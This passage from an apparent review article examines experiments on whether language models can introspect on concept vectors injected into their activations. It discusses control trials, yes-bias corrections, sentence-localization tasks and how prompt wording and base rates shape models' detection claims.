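In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so accuracy can't show which one the model's answers depend on. A gaslight trial separates them because the state may be unusual even though no one has altered the activations directly. A model that detects injections specifically should still answer no.

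When Gemma3-27B had only two answers available, it claimed an injection on none of the ordinary control trials, 10.9% of the injection trials and 48.5% of the gaslight trials. If the three kinds of trial were equally common, only about 18% of its yeses would come from an injection. If the experiment had included only injection trials and ordinary controls, every yes would have been correct. A model can therefore have a false-alarm rate of zero on control trials and still often claim an injection falsely on other kinds of prompts.

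Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B likewise claimed injections fairly often on injection trials and rarely on ordinary controls, and they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. Singh and colleagues remark that, at face value, the injection results would make Llama-3.1-70B considerably more introspective than the Claude model Lindsey tested. Qwen2.5-72B almost never claimed an injection in any condition, so its results have little bearing on the question.

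On a gaslight trial, the text of the prompt makes the model's output revolve around sushi, and the model is asked whether someone has put a thought into its mind. If it can only answer yes or no, it can't report what happened. Yes is wrong about the activations but not an unreasonable reading of the question. Singh and colleagues therefore also ran a three-way version. They told the model that a third of the trials had an injection, a third a manipulated prompt and a third neither, and asked it to start its answer with the matching number.

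The models did badly on this too. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and favoured the answer "injection". With another wording, it called injection trials "injection" and "prompt manipulation" about equally often. Qwen3-32B strongly preferred "neither". Gemma3-27B also failed, and Llama-3.1-8B was close to guessing on both kinds of manipulated trial.

These failures are hard to interpret because a model that always answered "injection" would be right on exactly a third of the trials, however much evidence it had about the other two conditions. As with Ferrara's constant answers, the probabilities the model assigned to the three options would be more informative than its choices.

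A model could also answer the gaslight trials correctly without introspection, by reading the text carefully and choosing "prompt manipulation". If it can't do that, its errors on those trials may come from misunderstanding the options or favouring one of the numbers. To find out how much of the failure is a reading problem, experimenters could ask the same model, in a separate conversation, whether a given text tries to make it discuss a particular word.

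The researchers also did not match how strongly the two manipulations affected the model. They used the same concepts, but 20 insistent sentences may disrupt the output far more than the injection did. That could explain why Gemma3-27B claimed an injection more than four times as often with the text. The researchers could apply Ferrara's idea of impact matching by cutting the text to one or two lines, until its effect on the output resembled the injection's.

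### Whether an irregularity is enough

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' answers may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They argue that success with only two possible answers can't establish introspection, though they don't claim that the models lack it. Introspection in their strong sense requires a second-order representation, which is an internal state that represents something about another internal state. To show that accuracy isn't enough, they describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of the activations exceeds a threshold. This rule could detect injections reliably without monitoring anything in their sense.

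Detecting an irregularity is arguably still detection. The model reads the same text on injection and no-injection trials, so a reliable difference in its answers must come from its activations. Singh and colleagues grant this. The gaslight result doesn't weaken that comparison, because a model might give the same answer to strange text by reading it and to an injection through a different, internal mechanism.

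The reply supports the claim that the model detects disturbances, which is close to what Lederman and Mahowald argue, but not the claim that it knows someone altered its activations. To support the second claim, the model would have to answer differently when an equally unusual state came from the prompt, and none of the models has reliably done so.

Singh and colleagues now claim a weaker connection between this test and introspection. In an earlier version of their paper, they called the ability to tell injected states from prompted ones a minimal requirement for second-order processing. In the current version, they accept that a genuine monitor might represent its own states without knowing where they came from, and that a model could pass by recognising a telltale mark of an injection, without any monitoring.

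The earlier version also raised doubt about whether any model could pass the three-way test in general. Some text probably exists that would put a model into nearly the same state as a given injection. If the two states were identical at every point that affects the answer, no model could report the difference, however good its introspection. The test is therefore fair only where the two manipulations produce distinguishable states. A linear probe trained to separate injection trials from gaslight trials would show whether they do.

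## Testing whether the injection itself pushes answers towards yes

A false-alarm rate measured without an injection can't show whether adding a vector makes "yes" more likely for reasons unrelated to noticing the vector. For example, an injection might disrupt the model enough to make it less sure of every answer, so a model that normally denies having injected thoughts would deny them less often. It would never raise a false alarm, and its "yes" answers would be reliable signs of an injection. But under the same injection, it might also answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether the Earth is flat.

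The remedy is to inject the same vector, at the same layer and strength, while asking a question whose true answer is no. This gives four rates instead of two:

| | Detection question | Control question (true answer "no") |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing injected | False-alarm rate | Ordinary error rate |
| Concept injected | Hit rate, H | Control yes rate, K |

Suppose the model detects a share D of the injections, and the push towards yes makes it say yes on a share K of the rest. Then

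H = D + (1 − D)K, so D = (H − K) ÷ (1 − K)

With a hit rate of 50% and a control yes rate of 30%, D is about 29%. If both rates are 50%, D is zero, even if the model never raises a false alarm. The formula assumes that the injection pushes the answers to both questions towards yes equally. Researchers disagree mostly about which control questions make that assumption reasonable.

### Plain factual questions

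As a control, Lindsey injected concept vectors while asking unrelated questions that call for a no, and reported that yes answers did not become more common. Godet points out in *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), a LessWrong post, that Lindsey lists the questions but doesn't present the data.

Lederman and Mahowald give more detailed figures in a paper first titled *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026). They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 20 questions, such as "Do penguins live at the North Pole?" and "Are you a human?". For each model, they took the ten concepts it detected most often and injected each at 15 layers and 5 strengths, for 750 trials per question.

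Without an injection, Qwen answered no to 18 of the questions. Under injection, it answered yes on fewer than 3% of trials for 17 of them. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%, which may be related to Qwen's habit of naming apples. Llama answered no to 19 questions without an injection, and under injection its rate of yes answers rose noticeably only for "Do snakes have eyelids?", to 11.2%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that injection doesn't create a general bias towards yes.

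These averages could hide a stronger push at particular layers. A question with a 3% yes rate averaged over all 15 layers could have a rate of 45% at one layer and zero at the others. Detection also varies greatly by layer, so a control yes rate is most useful when it comes from the same layer and strength as the hit rate it is compared with.

The models also got a few questions wrong without an injection. Qwen said yes when asked whether it could remember previous conversations and whether household fires could destroy diamonds. Under injection, it said yes to these questions on only 54.0% and 51.5% of trials, and Llama said yes to the diamond question on 30.1%. The researchers asked each question only once without an injection, so it isn't clear how consistently the models would have repeated their original answers. If they would have repeated them consistently, the injection made them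 more likely to say no, which a simple push towards yes wouldn't do.

### When the push stops short of a yes

An injection can make "yes" much more likely without making it the model's answer, so Godet measured the logit difference between "yes" and "no" instead of counting answers.

Godet mainly tested Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409, an open model with 22 billion parameters. Godet added an "all caps" vector at the last token of the prompt and asked either whether the model detected an injected thought or whether it believed that 1+1=3. The logit difference rose with injection strength in much the same way for both questions, and it followed the same pattern across layers. Godet saw the same effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

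At a strength of about 6, the Mistral model answered yes to the question about an injected thought and no to the arithmetic question. The logits show that the injection was pushing both answers towards yes, but not yet enough to change the arithmetic answer. A researcher who looked only at the answers at that strength would wrongly conclude that the injection affected only the introspective question.

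Godet used one vector in the main demonstration, and the result doesn't hold for every vector and model. In a reply to the post, a reader described similar tests on two Gemma 2 models with word-based vectors and Lindsey's prompt. With the "sandwich" vector, answers to the introspective question shifted towards yes at lower injection strengths than answers to the control question, but with the "water" vector the two shifts were much harder to separate. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, separated them clearly in more cases.

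Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) found an even closer match between detection and control questions in Llama-3.1-8B. They added the control questions when they revised their paper, *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, and retitled it *Detecting the Disturbance*. The model read a sentence and then answered either a question about whether it had detected a thought injected there or an unrelated control question, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injection raised the logit difference by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the control questions, from a baseline of −3.96. The two shifts correlated at 0.999.

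If "yes" and "no" are the only likely answers, a logit difference of −3.96 means a 2% chance of yes. Adding 3.19 raises that to about 32%. This model could therefore have a respectable hit rate and a low false-alarm rate without responding to the question about injected thoughts any differently from other questions. Hahami and colleagues argue that a general shift in the logits can fully explain success on yes-or-no detection.

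### Pushed towards yes or towards uncertainty

*Introspection or entropy* extends the comparison to 14 open models. It measures how far an injection shifts the answer to the detection question towards yes, then subtracts the shift on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?". The difference averaged +0.013 logits across all models, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to +0.163.

Although the average difference is zero, injection affected the two kinds of question very differently in some models, and in opposite directions. The difference was +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B and +3.27 for Llama-3B, but −2.83 for Qwen-32B and −2.79 for OLMo-7B.

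The post argues that injection makes the model less certain, which shrinks the gap between the yes and no logits and so moves confident answers towards their opposite. This is a better explanation than a general bias towards yes. To test it, the author asked questions with obvious yes answers, such as "Is the Earth round?". Injection moved several models towards no on these, including Qwen-235B and a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. Across all the questions, the initial gap between the logits largely predicted the direction and size of the shift.

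If this is right, unrelated factual questions are poor controls even when a researcher measures them carefully, because they start from a different place. In this invented example, an injection removes 74% of any logit difference and the model detects nothing:

| | Detection question | "Is the Earth flat?" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference without injection | −4 | −15 |
| Chance of yes without injection | 1.8% | almost 0 |
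| Logit difference with injection | −1.04 | −3.9 |
| Chance of yes with injection | 26% | 2% |

Before the injection, the detection question and the factual question have different logit differences, which entirely explains two conflicting results. The model seems to detect injections, since its hit rate is 26% and its control yes rate is only 2%. But its logits seem to show the opposite, because the injection moved the factual question by 11.1 and the detection question by only 2.96. A fair control question needs roughly the same logit difference as the detection question before the injection, and "Is the Earth flat?" is unlikely to have it.

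Loss of certainty alone can't raise the chance of yes above 50%, though, because shrinking a negative difference brings it closer to zero but never past it. Other, unrelated effects might still push the difference past zero for individual vectors, so a few concepts with very high detection rates aren't decisive. An average well above 50% would be hard to explain by loss of certainty, but Qwen3-235B's detection rate of 53.9% at layer 30 is only just above that mark.

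Lederman and Mahowald also have evidence against this explanation in the largest models. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. On injection trials where the model denied detecting anything, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" rose sharply in the middle layers, then fell back near the end. On the 20 control questions, injection left this ratio at or below its normal level in most layers, whereas a general loss of certainty should have raised it. But the lens gives only a rough reading of what a middle layer contributes, and injecting at some layers did modestly raise the ratio on the control questions in later layers.

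*Introspection or entropy* also tries the reversed question mentioned earlier, "Was this a control trial?" A model that detects the injection should move towards no. Qwen-235B did, but it also moved towards no on questions about plain facts. Qwen-14B moved strongly towards yes, the answer that would be correct if nothing had been injected. Mistral-123B moved towards no on the reversed question and towards yes on the factual ones, which is closer to what a model that detects the injection would do. The post's author suspects that some of these models may have misunderstood the question.

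Another test in the post uses a control question that differs from the detection question by one word. The author injected one concept, such as masquerades, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought about a different one, such as oceans. The true answer is no, but the question still mentions injected thoughts and follows the usual introduction. None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards yes when the named concept matched the injected one. The author takes this as evidence against introspection. But a model that detected disturbances without knowing their content would fail the test in the same way, so the result mainly rules out that the yes answers depend on recognising the concept.

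### Having hands, and a thought in a cow

Lederman and Mahowald also tried controls that keep most of the original prompt but replace what the model is supposed to detect. These avoid some of the problems with plain factual questions, because the model still has to judge an unusual claim after a researcher tells it that half of the trials are controls.

In one version, the researcher claims to be able to alter whether the model has hands it can feel, then asks whether it has them. Lederman and Mahowald injected all 821 of their concepts while asking this question and similar ones about seeing images, touching things and seeing the user's face. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen answered that it had hands on 29% of trials.

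In another version, the researchers tell the model that Donald Trump will inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half of the trials, then ask, "Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?" Qwen always said no without an injection. With one, its yes rate peaked at 16.3% at layer 30 and declined at later layers. The researchers compare this with detection rates of 30–60% for injected thoughts at the same strengths.

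The cow question is a cleaner measure of a push towards yes than the hands question. In the hands prompt, the researcher says that they will change the model's internals to produce the feeling. A model that noticed a disturbance might reasonably take it as a sign that this was a "hands" trial and say yes, so some of the 29% could be cases where the model detected the disturbance but misdescribed it. Noticing a disturbance would give Qwen no reason to say yes to the cow question.

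If H is the 53.9% detection rate at layer 30 and K is the 16.3% from the cow question, the formula gives a D of about 45%. Using the 29% from the hands question as K gives about 35%. These figures are rough, partly because the rates may not cover the same strengths. Still, if the push towards yes is no stronger on the original question, it leaves a substantial share of Qwen's claims at that layer unexplained. That assumption may be too generous, since Qwen presumably finds an injected thought more plausible than hands or a telepathic president, and may need less of a push to accept it.

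### Was another model injected?

In a third control, the model reads a transcript in which a researcher explains thought injection to another AI model, the other model replies "Ok.", and the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought. The transcript ends before the other model answers. The researchers then inject the vector into the model reading the transcript while asking it whether a thought was injected into the other model. Its only evidence about the other model is the reply "Ok."

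Without an injection, Qwen and Llama always answered no. With one, they often said that the *other* model had received an injected thought. At many layers they said yes to this question about as often as to the original question about themselves, and at layers 65 to 75 Qwen sometimes said yes to it more often. The gap was large at earlier layers. At layer 25 and strength 6, Qwen claimed an injection in itself 51 percentage points more often than in the other model. Llama's largest gap was 15 points, at layer 40.

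Lederman and Mahowald have changed their interpretation of this gap. In the first version of their paper, they suggested that an injected model expects text about the injected concept, finds the ordinary prompt surprising and infers that something is wrong. The model could draw that inference about itself or the other model, since the surprising "Ok." appears in both prompts. They therefore took the model's extra claims about itself as evidence that it has direct access to its internal state.

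They later noticed that the prompt about another model was also much longer, so they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, presenting the same transcript as a conversation with "yourself". With these prompts, Qwen's yes rates at early layers dropped to about the same level as with the prompt about another model. One of them asked whether Qwen detected an injected thought now, based on its current internals, so the correct answer was yes. Length seems to suppress correct claims as well as mistaken ones, so the yes rates from the long prompt about another model probably understate how much the injection pushes answers towards yes.

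To remove the difference in length, they wrote a short prompt in which the researcher addresses two models, Qwen and "Chat", and asks Qwen whether it detects a thought in Chat. Qwen made many more false claims about Chat than it had about the model in the long transcript, but at many layers it still made significantly fewer than it did about itself. This supports their original reading, but they are less confident in it than they were, because the results depend heavily on the prompt and Chat has a role that Qwen wouldn't have seen in training.

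The current version interprets the high rates at later layers as a sign of a bias towards yes for claims in this format. The cow question is a useful control at the earlier layers because its prompt is about as short as the original, which avoids the problem of length. At layer 30, Qwen claimed that it had been injected far more often than it endorsed the story about the cow.

### Asking where the injection is

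Forced-choice tasks avoid a push towards yes, because "yes" isn't one of the possible answers. In *Introspection via localization*, published on LessWrong in December 2025, Godet showed a model five short numbered sentences and injected a vector into the tokens of one of them. The prompt supplied the start of the answer, up to "It is located in SENTENCE", so the model only had to give the number.

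Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The same vector was injected into each of the five sentences in turn, so if it biased the model towards answering 3, the model would still be right only once in five. Godet found above-chance accuracy in models with about one billion parameters or more, and accuracy generally improved with size. Gemma3-27B reached 98% with injections at layer 18, the best result in a search over layers with 50 predictions per layer.

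Hahami and colleagues made the task harder by using ten sentences, which lowers chance accuracy to 10%. Llama-3.1-8B reached 88%, even though it had shown no specific response on the yes-or-no question. They also injected a thought into each of two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. Accuracy reached 83%, against 50% for guessing. The model succeeded on both tasks only when they injected at the earliest layers, and its accuracy in locating the sentence fell to chance or below for injections at layers 11 to 20.

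The pairwise comparison is much better evidence than the strength test in the first version of their paper. In that test, the model had to call an injection weak, moderate, strong or very strong. At the best setting it was right on 70% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. But every trial at that setting used a strength of 9, so the correct answer was always "moderate", and a model that said "moderate" 70% of the time for any reason would have scored the same. Over all settings, the model was right on only 18.3% of trials.

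Godet argues that high accuracy in locating the sentence can't be faked and must reflect introspection. The accuracy does show that the answer depends on where the injection was, since the text is the same each time. But the model might be choosing the sentence that seems oddest. Accuracy was at chance when Godet changed the question to "Which sentence do you prefer?", so the injection doesn't make the model name that sentence regardless of the question.

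Other questions give a different result. In a reader's repeat of the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, the model named the injected sentence 89.2% of the time when asked about injected thoughts and 90.0% when asked "which is most abstract?". Godet had made the vectors from pairs such as dog and animal, which may have made the injected sentence seem more abstract. When asked which sentence was most concrete, the model named the injected one 1% of the time, well below chance.

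Another reader put typing errors in one sentence without changing the activations. When asked where the injected thought was, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma3-27B picked that sentence every time. When one sentence had an injection and another had typing errors, Qwen chose the errors on 93.8% of trials and the injection on 6.1%. Warning it that an odd-looking sentence might be a decoy made almost no difference. As with the gaslight prompts described earlier, the model didn't reliably distinguish a change to its activations from strange text.

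Hahami and colleagues' measurements inside Llama-3.1-8B suggest how this could happen. They injected at layer 2, and at layer 3 all 32 attention heads increased their attention most towards the injected sentence on every trial. Attention does the same job when the model reads ordinary text, and the researchers conclude that the model finds the injection with general-purpose machinery. The model needed many more layers to turn this into an answer. On a five-sentence version of the task, predictions read off at layer 4 were 28% accurate, rising to 72% by layer 20. A late injection may leave too few layers for the model to work out the answer.

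### Is there one direction that means yes?

If an injection produces a yes because its vector points partly along a direction that favours "yes", that direction alone should determine which concepts the model detects. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues test this prediction in two experiments on the internals of Gemma3-27B.

The researchers first split their 500 concepts into 242 "successes", with detection rates of at least 32%, and 258 "failures". They averaged the vectors in each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They could then split any concept vector into the part along this direction and the rest. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) splits into (3, 0) along the direction and a remainder of (0, 4).

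Next they combined one part of a success's vector with the other part of a failure's. If only the direction mattered, a vector with a success's part along it should be detected as often as a success, whatever the rest contained.

| Part along the direction | Rest of the vector | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 66.1% |
| Success | Failure | 44.4% or 34.2% |
| Failure | Success | 39.0% or 32.8% |
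| Failure | Failure | 8.8% |

The mixed vectors each have two rates because the researchers made them in two ways, by altering successes and by altering failures. All four rates lie well between the extremes, so both parts of the vector affect detection by similar amounts.

The second experiment injected the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, and then its exact opposite, B − A. Suppose the model says yes when the injected vector extends far enough along a fixed direction d. Since

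d · (A − B) = −d · (B − A)

at most one of the two can push the model towards yes. Yet both triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of successes, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of failures. The researchers also removed the main direction from the success vectors and found three further directions that could trigger detection both ways round.

These experiments are good evidence against a single "yes" direction, but much weaker evidence against the loss of certainty that Godet and *Introspection or entropy* describe, which doesn't require any particular direction. If any large disturbance makes a confident "no" less confident, A − B and B − A should both raise the chance of yes, and both parts of a concept vector should contribute. Macar and colleagues measured only answers to the detection question in these two experiments. Repeating the experiments with control questions that start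 from a similar logit difference would test this explanation. If opposite vectors raised the chance of yes only on the detection question, a general loss of certainty couldn't be responsible.

### The right answer by the wrong route

A model could pass every control described so far even if its reports about its internal state aren't based on that state. Morris and Plunkett raised this possibility in a November 2025 post, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, which Hahami and colleagues discuss. An injection changes the model's internal state, but it may also cause a correct report about that state by a route that bypasses it.

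A pump might fill a tank and also move the needle of the fuel gauge through a separate wire. Whenever the pump runs, the tank is full and the gauge is right, but the gauge isn't measuring the fuel and would still read "full" if someone drained the tank. Comparing the gauge with the tank after each run of the pump would never reveal the fault.

Bypassing is easiest to see when the model names the injected concept. A "bread" vector directly favours the word "bread", so a model's report that it is thinking about bread could be true without depending on its representation of bread. *Introspection or entropy* calls this direct route "concept leakage". A bypass can also affect the yes answer, but control questions reveal this only if the bypass affects their answers too. They would not reveal an injection that made "yes" more likely only after the words "injected thought".

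One way to limit the injection's direct effect on the answer is to stop it before the model answers. Lederman and Mahowald compared Qwen's answers when the injection covered only the prompt with those when it continued through the answer. Detection rates were similar, with no significant difference at several layers and small differences at the others. With prompt-only injection, however, the model named the injected concept much less often at layer 50 and beyond. Naming the concept therefore relied heavily on the vector still being active, but detection didn't. The vector could still influence the first word of the answer, because the model chooses that word using its activations at the end of the prompt.

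*Latent Introspection* injects the vector only during an earlier part of the conversation and switches it off before the model reads the question. In a reply to *Introspection or entropy*, one of the *Latent Introspection* researchers objects that the post kept the injection running throughout the answer, which adds noise to the logits and makes leakage unavoidable. Once the vector is off, it can influence the model only through the traces it left in the stored activations for earlier tokens. The researcher argues that if the model correctly names the concept under those conditions, that is strong evidence of introspection.

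However, traces can also bypass the state. Lederman and Mahowald note that an injection's effects may persist without the model recognising them as being about itself. A leftover trace of the concept of bread could make the word "bread" more likely, just as an earlier mention of toast would.

To test for a bypass directly, a researcher would inject the concept, remove the resulting state at a later layer while leaving the injection's other effects in place, and see whether the report changed. That requires knowing which activations make up the state. When the question is only whether someone injected something, it isn't obvious what the state is, since the fact to be reported is the injection itself. The most promising place to try this is in the internal features that Macar and colleagues traced between the injection and the answer, which a later section describes.

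## Prompts that tell the model it may be tampered with

The standard prompt tells the model about injected "thoughts" before asking whether it detects one. This could itself produce the result, because a model trained to continue conversations plausibly might claim to detect an injected thought when the prompt makes one sound likely, then describe it in words the prompt supplied.

Psychologists face the same difficulty with human volunteers. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, Martin Orne (1962) used the term "demand characteristics" for cues that suggest to participants what result the experimenter expects, and so influence how they behave.

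The wording of a prompt can change the false-alarm rate, the hit rate, and the details a model adds to a correct "yes", such as how the thought felt. No-injection trials measure only the false-alarm rate. A prompt that produces no false alarms could therefore still be the source of everything the model says after "yes".

### Asking without an announcement

Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1's false-alarm rate rose from zero to 20% when the prompt left out the announcement and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" If the announcement led models to claim injections, removing it should have lowered the rate. With an injection, the model said yes to the same question on 42% of trials.

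Assuming 50 trials of each kind, the model said yes 10 times without injection and 21 times with it. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so the injection probably did make a yes more likely. But Lindsey thought only two of the 50 answers under injection suggested awareness. With "amphitheaters" injected, the model described concert halls "made of pure cognitive structure", and with "memories" it mentioned different textures of remembering.

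How the open question compares with the announcing prompt depends on the scoring. The gap between the rates of yes answers with and without an injection is similar, at 22 points for the open question and 20 for the announcing prompt. By d′, the open question does worse, at 0.64 compared with about 1.76. It does worse still if the model must name the concept to score a hit. The gap is then 4 − 20 = −16 points, counting the two suggestive answers as hits.

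A yes to the open question isn't clearly false, though. A model could answer yes because an unexplained question about unusual experiences is itself a little unusual. When the prompt announces possible tampering, the question is about a specific event that either happened or didn't, so a yes is a much stronger claim. This may be why prompts with the announcement have fewer false alarms.

Lindsey interprets the announcement as improving the model's ability to detect injections. It might instead help the model report something it would have detected anyway, by indicating what kind of answer the researcher wants. Comparing the two rates can't show which explanation is right, because either effect would produce more correct reports.

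Lindsey also asked "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?", again without an announcement. Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept considerably more often than the other models did. These questions don't suggest tampering, but they also can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate, because any answer about a thought is acceptable when nothing is injected.

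### Seven wordings on two models

Macar and colleagues tried seven wordings on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, keeping the injection the same for each model.

| Wording | What the prompt does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Announces injections on half of the trials | No false alarms, moderate detection |
| Alternative | Also invites the model to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | No false alarms, moderate detection |
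| Skeptical | Claims that only 20% of trials have an injection and urges caution | No false alarms, moderate detection |
| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalises mentioning any concept | No false alarms, moderate detection |
| Structured | Requires a fixed answer format | Much less detection in Gemma3-27B, but not in Qwen3-235B |
| Hints | Describes injections as "strong associations" and "on the tip of your tongue" | More false alarms, less detection |
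| Unprompted | Doesn't mention injections and asks "Notice anything unusual?" | More false alarms, less detection |

The "unprompted" result agrees with Lindsey's finding that a model raises more false alarms when asked an open question than when told it may be tampered with. Three quite different models show this pattern, so it's unlikely to be specific to Claude.

The "hints" wording is more informative about demand characteristics because it suggests to the model how an injection might feel. Hits fell with this wording, whereas they would have risen along with false alarms if the suggestion had only made the models readier to say yes. In the LessWrong post accompanying *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers note that both "hints" and "unprompted" give the model less context about the injection. A phrase like "on the tip of your tongue" could describe almost any moment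 before an answer, so it may not help a model tell an injection from ordinary processing.

Suggestive language isn't necessary for a false alarm either, as the "Trial 30" prompt shows.

The choice of wording can also bias a published result. Singh and colleagues ran a conversational and an instruction-style wording of each task, and featured the one that reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some hits and very few false alarms. Choosing a wording by its results can inflate the hit rate, as choosing a layer that way can, but it can also make the false-alarm rate look too low. With only two wordings the bias is probably small, and Singh and colleagues published the results for both. Their choice also favoured the models, which still failed the three-way test with every wording that had worked in the two-way test.

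### Stating how often injections happen

A prompt that tells the model injections occur on half of the trials also gives it a base rate. Under the signal detection rule explained earlier, an observer maximizing accuracy should say yes when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1 if the stated rate is 50%, 4 if it is 20%, and ¼ if it is 80%.

Changing the stated rate from 50% to 20% should therefore make the observer require a likelihood ratio four times as high. Under the equal-spread model, that raises the criterion c by ln(4) ÷ d′. The next table applies this to an invented model with a hit rate of 38%, like Gemma3-27B's, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Its d′ is 2.27, so the criterion moves by 0.61 in either direction.

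| Stated injection rate | Predicted hit rate | Predicted false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 38% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 62% | 2.5% |

The model's sensitivity is the same in all three rows. A researcher can therefore raise or lower a model's hit rate considerably by changing the rate stated in the prompt, if the model uses that rate.

The "skeptical" wording partly tests whether models respond to the stated injection rate, because it gives the rate as 20% when the true rate is 50%. The models raised no false alarms with the original wording, so extra caution could only have reduced the number of injections they detected. They still detected injections at a moderate rate, which is consistent with either a modest adjustment or none. The wording also includes an instruction to be conservative, so even a clear drop wouldn't have shown whether the model was responding to the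 number or to the instruction.

Stating too high a rate is the bigger risk, since it should increase false alarms. This could be tested directly by stating rates of 20%, 50% and 80% in otherwise identical prompts. At the predicted false-alarm rate of 2.5%, 100 no-injection trials would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

### Removing the reason to say yes

The model may also say "yes" just as a way to mention the concept. An injected "bread" vector makes the model more likely to talk about bread, and under the standard prompt the only natural way to do so is to claim an injected thought about bread.

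Lindsey also used a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model could then mention an injected concept, such as bread, whether it said yes or no, so this prompt tests whether it says yes only because that answer lets it mention the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, close to the 20% with the original prompt.

That is nine successes, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 31%. If every original success had been a pretext, the rate should have fallen close to zero, which the interval rules out. But the interval includes 10%, so up to about half of the original successes could still have been pretexts.

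The "alternative" wording that Macar and colleagues used includes the same offer, and their "anti-reward" wording also penalises any mention of a concept, so a model would gain nothing by claiming detection in order to talk about bread. Both Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B still detected injections at moderate rates. The anti-reward prompt also rewards detection, which gives the model an open incentive to say yes, yet neither model raised a false alarm. For these two models, that is better evidence against simple compliance than the original prompt could provide.

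### Named characters and stories

Macar and colleagues also changed only the format of the conversation, this time only for Gemma3-27B. Post-trained models normally receive conversations in a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns as they were marked in training. The researchers compared this template with five other formats.

In three of these variants, Gemma3-27B detected fewer injections but still had a false-alarm rate of 0%. One presented the same dialogue as plain text without the template, another gave the detection task to the "user" instead of the assistant, and the third removed the role labels.

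The other two formats produced false claims. One was a third-person narrative about Alice, a researcher, and Bob, an AI. The other asked the model to write a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state.

A likely reason is that these prompts ask for fiction, or something close to it. A scene about an AI reporting its internal state is more interesting if the AI has something to report, so Bob's "yes" can be a sensible continuation of the text even without an injection, and may not be a claim by the model about itself. The role reversal shows that speaking as someone other than the assistant isn't enough to cause false claims.

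### A document that argues for introspection

*Latent Introspection*, by Theia Pearson-Vogel and three colleagues, uses the most extreme announcement so far. They mainly tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model built for programming. They injected concepts only into the first user message and a scripted reply, at layers 21 to 42 of 64. They then switched the injection off, asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message, and supplied the start of the answer, "The answer is". They recorded the probability of "yes" as the next token, so their hit and false-alarm rates are average probabilities over nine concepts, not counts of answers.

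The prompt begins like Lindsey's, including the statement that half of the trials are controls, but then adds, "A concept has been injected into this message and the next, prefilled message." This sentence appears on every trial, so it is false on those with no injection. An observer who believed it would say yes every time, but Qwen's probability of "yes" on the trials with no injection was 0.2%. Because the prompt contradicts itself, this isn't a clean test of a stated injection rate of 100%, but the model plainly didn't repeat what the researcher had told it.

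The hit rate was only 0.3%, so the model's answers revealed almost nothing about whether a concept had been injected. The researchers then added a document to the first message. It opens "You may have heard that you are unable to introspect, but this is incorrect", explains how a transformer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, and reproduces the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the hit rate rose to 39.9% and the false-alarm rate to 0.8%.

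The conference abstract of *Latent Introspection* describes the document as accurate information about how AI introspection works, while the paper's current version describes it as arguing that AI introspection is possible. The second description is fairer, because the document also tells the model what previous researchers found. If demand characteristics affect language models, this document should trigger the effect.

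The document must have made the model's answers depend much more on whether there had been an injection, because a general push towards yes can't account for the rise in hits. Without an injection, the document multiplied the odds of a yes by about four. The same effect on injection trials would have raised the hit rate from 0.3% to about 1.2%, but it rose to 39.9%.

The researchers also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, using a numbered list in a new random order each time. They used the logit lens to read the model's predicted numbers at layer 62 and measured how much these revealed about the injected concept, on a scale from 0 bits (nothing) to 3.17 bits (perfect identification). The document raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits (the lower value is 0.62 in the conference abstract). Encouraging the model to claim an injection would not help it identify the concept,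 so this is further evidence that the document did more than encourage such claims.

The model identified some concepts more reliably than others. It predicted "programming" on 99.7% of the trials where that concept was injected, but also on 43% of all trials. It predicted "love" on only 38.9% of the trials where that concept was injected, though rarely on other trials. Injecting "bread" never made the model much more likely to predict it.

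### Which part of the document matters

The document is long, encouraging and about introspection, and any of these properties might have helped. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore compared it with four other texts of similar length. One was meaningless Latin-style filler. Another was a cheerful gardening text that copies the original's opening by telling the model it may have heard that it can't grow vegetables on a small balcony. The other two were a history of introspection in human psychology and a poetic text about what captures attention.

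None of the four texts raised balanced accuracy (the average of the hit and correct-rejection rates) above 57%, compared with 70% for the document about AI introspection. Length, optimism and general topic therefore can't explain most of that document's effect on this model.

The poetic text did the most harm. With it, Qwen's false-alarm rate rose to 47%, and Qwen was less likely to answer yes when a thought had been injected than when none had. The text never mentions injected thoughts, but it says that what stands out "deserves your trust" and ends by urging the reader to trust the bet that such things matter. The document about AI introspection, which says outright that the model can introspect, barely affected false alarms.

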